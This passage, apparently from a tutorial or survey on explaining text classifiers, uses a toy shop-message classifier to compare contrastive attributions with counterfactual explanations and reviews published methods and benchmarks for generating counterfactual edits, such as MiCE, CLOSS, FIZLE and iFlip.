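| Erasure | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
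| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

The rewriting worked as intended. Replacing important words with a mask symbol made over 90% of the film reviews abnormal input for the general model, compared with between 1% and 11% when the editors rewrote them.

The attributions themselves did less well. On film reviews, the simplest methods clearly beat a random choice for the task-trained model, but by much less for the general model. On news, they were barely better than random for the task-trained model, and no method was consistently better for the general model. The news results are particularly discouraging for contrastive explanations, because news was the only dataset with more than two labels, where the choice of foil could matter.

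The poor results for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients may be partly due to how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed them. They rescaled the fact's and the foil's attributions to the same overall length before subtracting. For the shop's message, this would give "phone" a score of −0.15 instead of 0, so a word that favours neither label would count as evidence for Delivery. They also used only five steps for Integrated Gradients; Nguyen's results were still inaccurate after 200 steps.

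Every method in the test was contrastive, so the results can't show whether naming a foil made the attributions more faithful. Running the plain versions through the same test would answer that question.

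## Counterfactual explanations and how they differ from contrastive ones

The formal definition of a counterfactual explanation asks for the nearest input that gets a different output from the model. If x is the original input, f(x) is its output and d measures the distance between two inputs, the counterfactual explanation is

the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

If the person asking has a foil in mind, the condition becomes f(x′) = foil. The two parts of the definition give two criteria for judging a proposed counterfactual. They are validity, which is whether the model actually gives a different output when run on the changed input, and minimality, which is how close the changed input stays to the original.

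### Possible worlds and a formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the bank's model works.

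The idea of a nearest alternative comes from David Lewis, who held that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. Lewis starts from a change and asks what would have followed. Wachter and colleagues also look for the "closest possible world", but they start from the output someone wants and look for the smallest change that leads to it.

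Their formula turns this search into a calculation:

minimise over x′ and maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. The optimisation software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can also run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

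The formula leaves open how to measure distance, which can completely change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average. One student had a predicted score of −0.19, and the program looked for changes that would raise it to the average of 0:

| Distance measure | Race (coded 0 or 1) | Exam | Grade-point average |
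|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| The same, with race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Each variable divided by its standard deviation | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

The first counterfactual contains a value for race that doesn't exist. The next one mostly raises the student's grades, and the last one mostly raises the exam score. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so a large improvement in grades counts as a small change under ordinary distance.

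A program can move an exam score from 30.5 to 33.0 in tiny steps, but there is no word partway between "broken" and "late". Programs for text therefore usually search through possible edits.

### One message, several counterfactuals

For the shop's message, "My phone came late and broken", let the distance be the number of words added or deleted. Three different changes of one word each give the message a new label:

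| Change | Returns | Delivery | Billing | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "broken" | 2 | 4 | 0 | Delivery |
| Add a second "late" | 5 | 6 | 0 | Delivery |
| Add "invoice" | 5 | 4 | 6 | Billing |

All three are equally close to the original, so the definition doesn't determine which one to give. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person can't change. Their program finds different counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points.

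Attributions can't show that adding "invoice" would change the label, because they divide the score among the words that are present. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies the 6 points for "invoice" by the number of times the word occurs, which is zero. If the baseline text contained "invoice", the word's absence would receive an attribution, but someone would have to think of the word first.

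A program that only deletes words could not find a change that sends the shop's message to Billing either, because none of the message's words scores for that label. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website "adult".

### Comparing outputs and changing inputs

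A contrastive explanation compares the model's output with a specific alternative, called the foil, for the same input. A counterfactual explanation gives another input that produces a different output. Any different output will do, so the foil doesn't have to be specified.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ even when both use the same foil. With Delivery as the foil, the contrastive attributions show that "broken" increased Returns' lead by three points and "late" reduced it by two. The counterfactual "My phone came late" shows that removing "broken" is enough to change the label, but it doesn't show that "late" counted towards Delivery.

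For Billing, the two explanations share no words. The contrastive attributions are to "broken" and "phone", while the counterfactual adds "invoice" to the text. Deleting "broken" and "phone" would not make the model predict Billing, because "late" would still give Delivery two points.

According to Miller, most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual, so people have to find the difference themselves by comparing the two texts. That is easy with a short message. After running the model on "My phone came late", they have two messages with two labels, and the messages differ only in the missing word "broken". But if a program rewrites a whole paragraph, they have to work out which changes mattered.

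Attributions and counterfactuals partly overlapped in an experiment on images. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest sets whose change could flip the label, about 60 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP values. About 40% of the SHAP pixels were also in those sets, compared with about 8% expected by chance, so the two methods clearly pick up some of the same information.

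### How people look for causes

McGill and Klein (1993) make a related distinction in psychology. People reason counterfactually when they ask whether an event would have happened without a candidate cause, and contrastively when they compare the event with other cases to find what is distinctive about it. Two experiments in the paper suggest that people are more likely to reason contrastively when they have no candidate cause in mind, and may reason counterfactually when asked to assess one.

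A manager with no idea why a message went to Returns would therefore probably compare it with other messages. A manager who suspected the word "late" could delete it and run the classifier again, but the label would still be Returns. A program that generates counterfactual explanations both finds candidate changes and tests them.

Counterfactual and contrastive reasoning can pick out different causes. Suppose another customer writes, "My phone came late, very late, and broken", and the model labels it Delivery by 6 points to 5. Deleting "broken" from the original message changes that message's label, so the word is a counterfactual cause of the label. But the second "late" explains why the two messages got different labels, since "broken" appears in both.

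*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposed that people use the counterfactual and contrastive tests together to look for an "abnormal condition". In Hesslow's barn example, the cigarette passes both tests, but the oxygen passes only the counterfactual one.

### Miller's theorem

Miller proves a theorem that connects contrastive and counterfactual explanations. In his definition, a contrastive cause pairs a feature's actual value with the value that would have helped bring about the foil. If you replace the actual value with the foil's value in every contrastive cause, the foil happens instead of the fact. In his arthropod example, changing both the bee's stinger and its wings gives "Fly".

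The proof is by contradiction. If these replacements didn't produce the foil, some other feature would also have to change, so its actual value would differ from the one required for the foil. But then that feature would be a contrastive cause, and the list already includes all of those.

The theorem requires the complete list of contrastive causes. It also assumes that the foil is possible, that the fact and foil can't both happen, and that whoever gives the explanation knows the whole model, which nobody does for a large language model. Replacing the word that has the highest contrastive attribution may therefore fail to produce the foil.

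The theorem also does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual. Suppose the only allowed changes to the shop's message are deleting "broken" and adding a second "late". Both are contrastive causes of Returns rather than Delivery, so the theorem's counterfactual includes both changes, even though either alone would be enough.

The theorem also seems to need the unstated assumption that the changes don't cancel each other out. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels "The film was good" as positive. Adding "not" makes the label negative, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Both are contrastive causes by Miller's definition, but making both changes gives "The film was not bad", which is positive again. Miller limits the theorem to values that are consistent with one another, but this doesn't rule out the example, since a sentence can contain both "not" and "bad". The proof assumes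 that if the foil hasn't happened, something else still needs to change, but here the solution is to undo one of the changes.

### When either of two words is enough

Suppose the shop adds "cracked" to its classifier with the same scores as "broken", and a customer writes, "My phone came late, cracked and broken." Returns gets 8 points and Delivery gets 4. If you delete just one of those two words, Returns still wins by 5 to 4. The label is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it.

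As with "broken" and "smashed", testing one deletion at a time would miss both words. The nearest counterfactual that uses only deletions removes both, which sends the message to Delivery by 4 to 2. This counterfactual is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the label needed both words. The contrastive attributions correctly give each word 3 points, but they don't directly show that one word would have been enough.

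If words can only be deleted, "broken" and "cracked" are each a sufficient set, meaning that either word alone is enough to keep the label. The only minimal set of words whose deletion changes the label is both words together.

These two kinds of set determine each other. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) formally defines a set of features as able to flip the label if some input gets a different label and agrees with the original on every feature outside the set. A flipping set must include at least one feature from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would keep the label the same. The minimal flipping sets are exactly the sets that do this with no redundant features. The same rule recovers the minimal sufficient sets from the flipping sets. Mathematicians call this minimal hitting set duality, and it comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on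 diagnosing faults.

Changing a single feature can therefore flip the label only if that feature is in every minimal sufficient set. "Broken" and "cracked" are each missing from one of the two sets, so no single deletion flips the label.

The duality also explains the three counterfactuals for the original message. When customers can add and repeat words, the sufficient set requires that "broken" is present, "invoice" is absent and "late" occurs only once. Each counterfactual breaks one of these conditions.

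Real models can have many more. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the minimal sets for models built from decision trees and trained on six datasets. The average number of flipping sets per input ranged from 2.0 to 66.8, and was 10.6 for a collection of emails. A person who sees only one counterfactual may therefore miss most of the ways to change the label.

The definition can also target a particular foil, as *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) points out, but then the duality fails. With Delivery as the foil, the shop's message has two flipping sets, the presence of "broken" and the number of times "late" occurs. Fixing both guarantees that the label won't be Delivery but doesn't guarantee Returns, because adding "invoice" would still produce Billing.

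### A typo that changes the label

If the customer had written "brokne", the classifier would have ignored the word, and the message would have gone to Delivery. This misspelling changes far fewer letters than deleting "broken" would. It meets the definition of a counterfactual, but would be a strange answer to a customer who asked why her message went to Returns.

Researchers who study attacks on AI models call changes like this adversarial perturbations. One method searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But the aims differ, because an attacker wants the new label to be wrong. After the typo, the new label is wrong because the phone is still broken, whereas Delivery is a reasonable label for "My phone came late".

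Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images work because they fall slightly outside the range of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual should both come from a possible world and be close to the original. This requirement rules out many altered images, but not the typo, because people often misspell words. Measuring distance in words would remove the typo's advantage over other edits, though replacing one word would still be a small change.

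A meaningless change can still reveal something important about a model. In the experiment with handwritten digits, changing a single pixel near the edge of a real image could make the model classify it as fake. The program that generated the fake digits sometimes left grey pixels there, and the model had learned to rely on them. A developer would want to know this, just as the shop's developer would want to know that the classifier can't handle misspellings.

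### Changing the words but not the facts

Raising the loan applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 would change the applicant's circumstances, but deleting "broken" from the customer's message would change only the text, because the phone would still be broken.

The classifier's scores support the claim that the customer's message would have gone to Delivery without the word "broken", but not the claim that it would have gone there if her phone hadn't been broken. With a working phone, she might have written, "My phone came late and I need an invoice", which would have gone to Billing. The classifier has only the words, so it gives "My phone came late" the same label whether the customer's phone works or she forgot to mention the damage.

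Miller makes a similar distinction in his arthropod example. A spider's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs, but in the program the number of legs helps determine the output. In the shop's case, the damage led the customer to write "broken", and the word led to the label.

Wachter and colleagues leave the causes of the input out of their method and treat its features as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. They also want people to be able to check their data for errors, and for that purpose it makes sense to change one entry by itself. For example, if a call-centre worker typed "broken" by mistake, deleting that word would be the right correction.

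### Conflicting names

The word "contrastive" appears in the names of several things that are closer to counterfactuals, and "counterfactual" sometimes refers to a contrastive question:

| Term | Meaning | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| "Contrastive explanation" in formal logic | A minimal set of features whose change can flip the label | Counterfactual, but without the new values |
| "Contrastive edit" in MiCE | A rewritten text that gets a chosen foil as its label | Counterfactual with a named foil |
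| "Contrastive explanation" in Čyras and colleagues | An answer to "why not?" or "what if?" | Both |
| "Counterfactual question" in Miller's 2021 paper | "Why P rather than Q?" | Contrastive |
| "Pertinent negative" | Something whose absence keeps the label the same | An absence that either type can cite |

Miller uses "counterfactual" because the foil didn't happen. In his 2018 preprint, he calls the same questions "alternative". In his 2021 paper, he also treats "pertinent negative" as another name for a foil, but a foil is an output, whereas a pertinent negative is something missing from the input. For the shop's message, the missing word "invoice" is a pertinent negative and the output Billing is the foil.

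Logicians don't agree on a name either. The sets they call contrastive explanations are also known as "counterfactual explanations" and "necessary reasons", according to *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025).

### Explaining the fact and the foil together

Geibinger and colleagues propose a framework that answers "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" together. The answer consists of a reason for the fact P, a reason for the foil Q and a context that both share. Combined with the context, the fact's reason must guarantee the fact and rule out the foil, and the foil's reason must do the reverse. The program looks for the shortest answer overall and breaks ties by choosing the one with the most shared context.

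Suppose each word in the shop's message can only be present or absent. To explain why the message goes to Returns rather than Delivery, we take as shared context that "late" is present and "invoice" is absent. In that context, the message goes to Returns with "broken" and to Delivery without it. The explanation leaves out "phone" because that word doesn't affect the choice.

The framework also shows that the simplest reasons don't always give the smallest change. In another example, a classifier labels any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. There are two ways to explain why it isn't a seagull:

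- **Smallest change:** it would be a seagull if it had no pouch and were small.
- **Shortest reasons:** it is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing.

The second answer changes three features instead of two but is still shorter overall, because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet", which the first answer has to keep as part of the context. Someone who wants a different output would probably prefer the smallest change, while one who wants to understand how the classifier separates pelicans from seagulls may prefer the shortest reasons.

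Geibinger and colleagues tested the framework on classifiers written as logical formulas. They proved that even for these, several versions of the problem are as hard as the search for the smallest sufficient set that Refaeli and colleagues studied in neural networks. Nobody has a usable formula for a large language model, so a program that explains such a model usually has to try edits to the input and run the model to see which ones change the output.

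## Finding edits that change a text classifier's decision

Running a text classifier on an edited text is easy, so methods for finding counterfactuals differ mainly in how they choose which edits to try.

### Too many edits to try

A program can't adjust a word in tiny steps until the label changes, as it can with an exam score. Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, point out that there is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences.

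Trying every edit is impossible too. The shop's message, "My phone came late and broken", has six words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 60,000 ways to replace one of them and 1.5 billion ways to replace two. For a 230-word film review, there are more than 2 trillion ways to replace two.

Most of these edits produce nonsense, which can still change the label. In an example from Robeer and colleagues, a classifier labels "I loved how the police helped me solve my case" as positive. Deleting a few words gives "the police me solve my case", which the classifier labels negative. Changing "loved" to "hated" also makes the label negative, but leaves a sentence that somebody might write. The first edit only shows how the classifier handles broken English, which people seldom want to know.

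People can write good edits, but slowly. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project in which each edited text cost about $0.80 and took four to five minutes to write and check.

### Deleting and replacing words

Martens and Provost's 2014 method, known as SEDC, only deletes words. In outline, it works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and run the classifier on what is left.
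2. Keep the deletion that lowers the current label's score the most.
3. If the label hasn't changed, repeat with the remaining words.

The first round is enough for the shop's message, because deleting "broken" changes the classifier's decision to Delivery. SEDC needs at most 210 runs of the classifier for a 20-word message, while trying every combination of deletions would take about a million. But its deletions leave gaps in the text.

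HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as a way to attack classifiers, replaces words instead. Running the classifier on every possible replacement would take too long, so HotFlip estimates their effects from gradients. Let g be the gradient of the foil's lead over the fact with respect to the old word's embedding. Then:

change in the foil's lead ≈ (embedding of new word − embedding of old word) · g

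The program can use these estimates to rank all the replacements at once. It then uses beam search, keeping the most promising few, adding another replacement to each and repeating until the label changes.

For the shop's classifier, the estimate is exact. The best single replacement for reaching Delivery changes "broken" to "late", which gives the unnatural sentence "My phone came late and late" and a score of 6 to 2. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, note that HotFlip does not check whether its replacements sound natural.

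CLOSS, which Pope and Fern published in 2021, fixes this by shortening the list of candidates. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from the words around them, first proposes replacements that fit the sentence. CLOSS then uses gradients and Shapley values to estimate how much each replacement helps in combination with the others. For the shop's message, it might propose "My phone came late and damaged". The classifier has no score for "damaged", so it assigns this message to Delivery by 4 points to 2.

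### MiCE trains an editor, then searches

Replacing one word at a time makes it hard to change a whole phrase. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) uses a second language model, the editor, to rewrite longer stretches of text.

The first stage trains the editor. The program takes a text and its label, uses the classifier's gradients to find the tokens that matter most for that label, and masks between 20% and 55% of the text. It puts the label before the masked text and trains the editor to restore the missing words. The editor learns which words tend to go with each label from many examples.

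The second stage searches for an edit to a particular text:

1. Put the foil in front of the text instead of its current label.
2. Mask a share of the tokens, starting with the most important.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
4. If one of them gets the foil as its label, try masking less. If none does, try masking more.

Step 4 is a binary search that starts with a range of shares from 0% to 55% and halves the range with each attempt. If four attempts produce no flip, the program keeps the three most promising edited texts and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

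If the label "Delivery" is placed before the text and "broken" is masked, the editor might write "My phone came late and to the wrong house". This reads well, and the classifier labels it Delivery.

The search takes a lot of computation because each round after the first can require generating 180 new texts and running the classifier on each. The search took 15 seconds on average for a film review of about 230 tokens.

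### Editors that work in one pass

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their edited versions. Each pair has a code for the type of edit, such as "negation". Given a new sentence and a code, Polyjuice writes an edited version of the sentence.

The editor doesn't use the classifier when it makes edits, so the same editor works for any classifier. But many of its edits don't change the label. If it changed the shop's message to "My phone came late but not broken", the label would still be Returns, by 5 points to 4, because the classifier has no score for "not".

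Robeer and colleagues' method, CounterfactualGAN, does learn from the classifier. A language model first encodes the text as a list of numbers. A second network, the generator, changes those numbers to suit the target label, and a decoder turns them back into text. Training minimises a sum of three terms for the generator:

unrealistic output + λ₁ × distance from the target label + λ₂ × failure to recover the original

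A third network, the discriminator, supplies the first two terms. It learns to tell real texts from generated ones and to reproduce the classifier's labels. For the third term, the generator converts its output back to the original label. Unnecessary changes make the original text harder to recover.

After training, the program doesn't need to search. But the generator changes numbers rather than words, and a small change in the numbers can cause a large change in the text.

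### Asking a language model for the edit

Large language models can write edits when prompted. FIZLE, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues published in 2024, has two versions. The simple version prompts the language model for a minimal edit that changes the label. The guided version first prompts it to list the important words, then to edit some of them.

In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried the guided version on news articles with Llama 3 8B. In 64.5% of cases, the model's list of important words included at least one that wasn't in the article. Their method instead takes the important words from attributions for a separate BERT classifier. It also shows the language model example edits, after checking that they change BERT's label.

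Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, also put attributions in the prompt. Even so, a language model that writes one edit and stops is guessing at how the classifier will respond. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, let it try again:

1. Ask the language model for an edit that should get the target label.
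2. Run the classifier on the edit, and stop if it gets that label.
3. Otherwise, return the edit with some feedback, and ask for a better one.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of important words, or the language model's criticism of its own edit. The loop ends after a fixed number of attempts.

Stopping at the first success matters. When the researchers let the language model keep revising, it sometimes undid a change that had already worked.

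### Measuring an edit

The flip rate is the share of proposed edits that are valid. Some studies count an edit as valid if it produces any new label. Ross and colleagues count it only if it produces the foil, which is a stricter test when there are more than two labels.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers usually count words and divide by the length of the original. Semantic similarity compares meaning instead. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, e(x) and e(x′), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

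similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (|e(x)| × |e(x′)|)

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word of the text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ given the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends heavily on the type of text. In the FitCF tests, it was 96 for unedited news articles and 310 for unedited snippets of film reviews. An edited snippet with a perplexity of 150 may therefore just be blander than the original. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the edited text's prediction loss by the original's, so a value near 1 means that the edited text is about as natural as the original.

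Diversity is how much several edits of the same text differ from each other. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) measures it by how few word sequences the edits share with the original text. This is an odd measure of diversity because two identical edits could both score well.

Improving an edit on one measure often makes it worse on another. Here are five edits meant to send the shop's message to Delivery:

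| Edited message | Label | Words edited | Reads naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My phone came late and | Delivery | 1 | No |
| My phone came late | Delivery | 2 | Yes |
| The courier brought my phone a week late | Delivery | 7 | Yes |
| My phone came late but not broken | Returns | 2 | Yes |
| My phone came late and damaged | Delivery | 1 | Yes |

Deleting only "broken" leaves the sentence incomplete, and fixing it requires deleting "and" too. The sentence about the courier is fluent, but it differs from the original in so many ways that a reader can't tell which change mattered.

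The conflict between similarity and flip rate is harder to avoid. A good classifier gives the same label to texts with the same meaning, so an edit has to change the meaning to flip the label. "My phone came late and damaged" does well on every measure only because the classifier is bad and treats "damaged" and "broken" differently, although a customer could use either word for the same phone.

### How MiCE did in its own tests

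Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, with the second most probable label as the foil. These are the results when the editor learned from the classifier's own labels:

| Dataset | Flip rate | Share of words edited | Loss compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, 6 labels | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
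| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

The high flip rates come mostly from the search. On film reviews, an editor without the first stage of training still flipped 99.5% of the labels, but it edited 36.0% of the words. This training therefore roughly halved the size of the edits, but only when the program gave the editor a label in both stages. Leaving the label out of either stage brought the share of edited words back up to at least 32.7%.

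People had also edited 76 of the film reviews to change their labels. They edited 14.9% of the words and MiCE edited 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. There were evidently several ways to change the same review's label.

An edit to 17.3% of a 230-token review changes about 40 tokens, and MiCE doesn't guarantee that all of those changes were necessary. To find out which ones mattered, a reader can restore the original words one at a time and run the classifier after each. If the classifier still gives the new label, that change wasn't needed.

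### Comparisons between methods

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. SST-2 consists of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the FIZLE edits. Similarity here is 1 minus the normalised edit distance.

| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
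|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS had the highest flip rate on both datasets, but the methods that write whole sentences produced more fluent text. Prompting did nearly as well as CLOSS on sentiment but much worse on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that the important words in QNLI are hard to identify without the classifier's gradients.

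Another possible reason is that some of CLOSS's edits exploit a weakness in the classifier, as "damaged" does in the shop's message. CLOSS flipped 99% of the QNLI labels with very small edits, and nobody checked whether the edited sentences had really gained or lost the answer. A language model that rewrites the sentence to add or remove the answer would not exploit those weaknesses, so it would get a lower flip rate.

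In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023) asked whether complicated editors are worth using. They call a method transparent if it searches by visibly removing or replacing words, and opaque if it changes a hidden list of numbers representing the text and decodes the result back into text. They also introduced two methods, Growing Net and Growing Language, that replace one word, then two, and so on until the classifier's label changes. Growing Net takes replacements, including antonyms, from WordNet, a database of related words. Growing Language uses words with embeddings similar to the original word's.

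They tested each method on 100 texts per task and three kinds of classifier. The table gives the range of flip rates across the classifiers:

| Method | Fake-news headlines | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 82–100% | 42–56% | 92–98% |
| Growing Net | 80–90% | 29–84% | 90–98% |
| Growing Language | 77–84% | 17–61% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | 21–26% | 14–17% | 29–33% |
| xSPELLS (opaque) | 68–78% | 91–98% | 76–91% |
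| CounterfactualGAN (opaque) | 9–18% | 3–14% | 48–50% |

The simple methods did at least as well as the opaque ones on headlines and reviews, but worse on spam. Delaunay and colleagues attribute this to the odd characters and informal language of text messages, which make it hard to find suitable replacement words. But xSPELLS also changed the texts more than any other method, which makes it easier to flip a label. Growing Net took between 1 and 11 seconds per text on average, compared with 16 to 219 for xSPELLS.

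The results for CounterfactualGAN are much worse than its creators reported. In their tests, 196 English speakers generally found its edits more natural than those of four other methods, and its F1 score for reaching a target label on SST-2 was 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The creators let the program produce five edits and keep the one closest to the target. They also chose the targets at random, so if a target could be the label a text already had, some successes required no change of label.

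When Delaunay and colleagues asked for a counterfactual to "This is one of Polanski's best films", CounterfactualGAN returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". Growing Language changed "best" to "worst". Yet CounterfactualGAN got the study's best plausibility score, which was calculated from a language model's predictions. One bad sentence doesn't show that the average score is wrong, but I wouldn't trust this measure unless people also read the edits.

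The study left out MiCE because of its computing cost, so it doesn't show that simple replacement beats a trained editor.

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, used three types of generator to explain how language models classified central-bank communications. Both experts and non-experts preferred the methods that made minimal changes, which is another reason to favour small edits. However, the generators may not have handled the specialist vocabulary well enough to write plausible edits, a problem that tests on film reviews can't detect.

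### The latest results

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (2026), Benoit Cea rebuilt MiCE because the original depended on outdated software. The new version, MMiCE, made smaller edits than the original and changed the classifier's decision far more often than Polyjuice did. It also works on Spanish text, including radiology reports that can have several labels.

The iFlip tests compared prompting methods on a BERT classifier. The table shows the flip rates with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. The last two columns are for SNLI, which tests whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The editor may change only one of those two sentences.

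| Method | Film reviews | News, 4 topics | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in the prompt (Nguyen and colleagues) | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| FIZLE, simple | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Causal What-Ifs (revises its own edits) | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip with written criticism | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |

iFlip paid for some of this with larger changes. On news, its edits had a semantic similarity of 0.53 to the originals, compared with 0.71 for FIZLE.

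Most of iFlip's improvement over FIZLE seems to come from checking the edit and trying again, and little from the feedback. With the smaller OLMo 2 7B as the editor, FIZLE flipped 30.8% of the news labels. iFlip flipped 74.2% without any feedback, and giving the editor the words with the highest SHAP values raised this only to 80.2%. A list of random words worked almost as well, at 79.4%. On SNLI premises, random words worked better than every list of important words.

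Three people also rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip and below 3 for the two other methods they saw. The difference is large, but three raters are too few for a firm conclusion.

The best method depends on whether the explainer has access to the classifier's gradients. With gradients, CLOSS and the MiCE family flip nearly every sentiment label with fairly small edits. Without them, iFlip has the best results among the prompting methods. The iFlip tests didn't include CLOSS or MiCE, and flip rates from separate studies aren't comparable because the classifiers and texts differ. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) introduces a shared benchmark to address this problem. The language models in these tests are well behind today's best, so prompting may now work better than it did in them.

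### Flips that reveal something

If a classifier changes a review's label from negative to positive when "terrible" is replaced with "great", it is working correctly. A sceptic could reasonably say that most counterfactuals are like this and that we learn nothing from them.

To answer the sceptic, we need to know whether the edit changed the correct label as well as the classifier's. The shop's message gives an example of each combination:

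| | Classifier's label changes | Classifier's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label changes** | My phone came late | My phone came late but not broken |
| **Correct label stays the same** | My phone came late and damaged | My phone came late and broken again |

The edit to "damaged" reveals a gap in the classifier's vocabulary, and the edit with "not broken" shows that it fails to handle negation. A program that searches for flips would discard the "not broken" edit because it leaves the decision unchanged. The flip rate counts "My phone came late" and "My phone came late and damaged" equally, although only the second reveals a fault.

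Even when an edit changes the label as expected, it can show that the remaining evidence wasn't enough to preserve the original label. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and the review contains the word "terrible" and a rating of 2/10. If changing "terrible" to "great" makes the label positive, the rating wasn't enough to keep it negative.

Ross and colleagues found a classifier that did depend on ratings. One review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and nothing else, and the label went from positive to negative. To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers took 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped with very small edits. For each token, they calculated:

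(share of all removals that were this token) / (share of all tokens in the reviews that were this token)

A high value means that MiCE removed the token more often than its frequency would predict. When the target was negative, the top five were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". When the target was positive, "4/10" came first, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible". The classifier may therefore have been ignoring the text of some reviews that had a score. Changing only the ratings in many reviews would test this more directly.

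Edits that change a model's answer can also help explain its mistakes. In one reading comprehension question, a man takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. Mark jokingly thanks him for "those two trips", his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had gone up twice. When MiCE's edit removed the joke, the answer changed to "only once", which suggests that the model had taken the joke literally.

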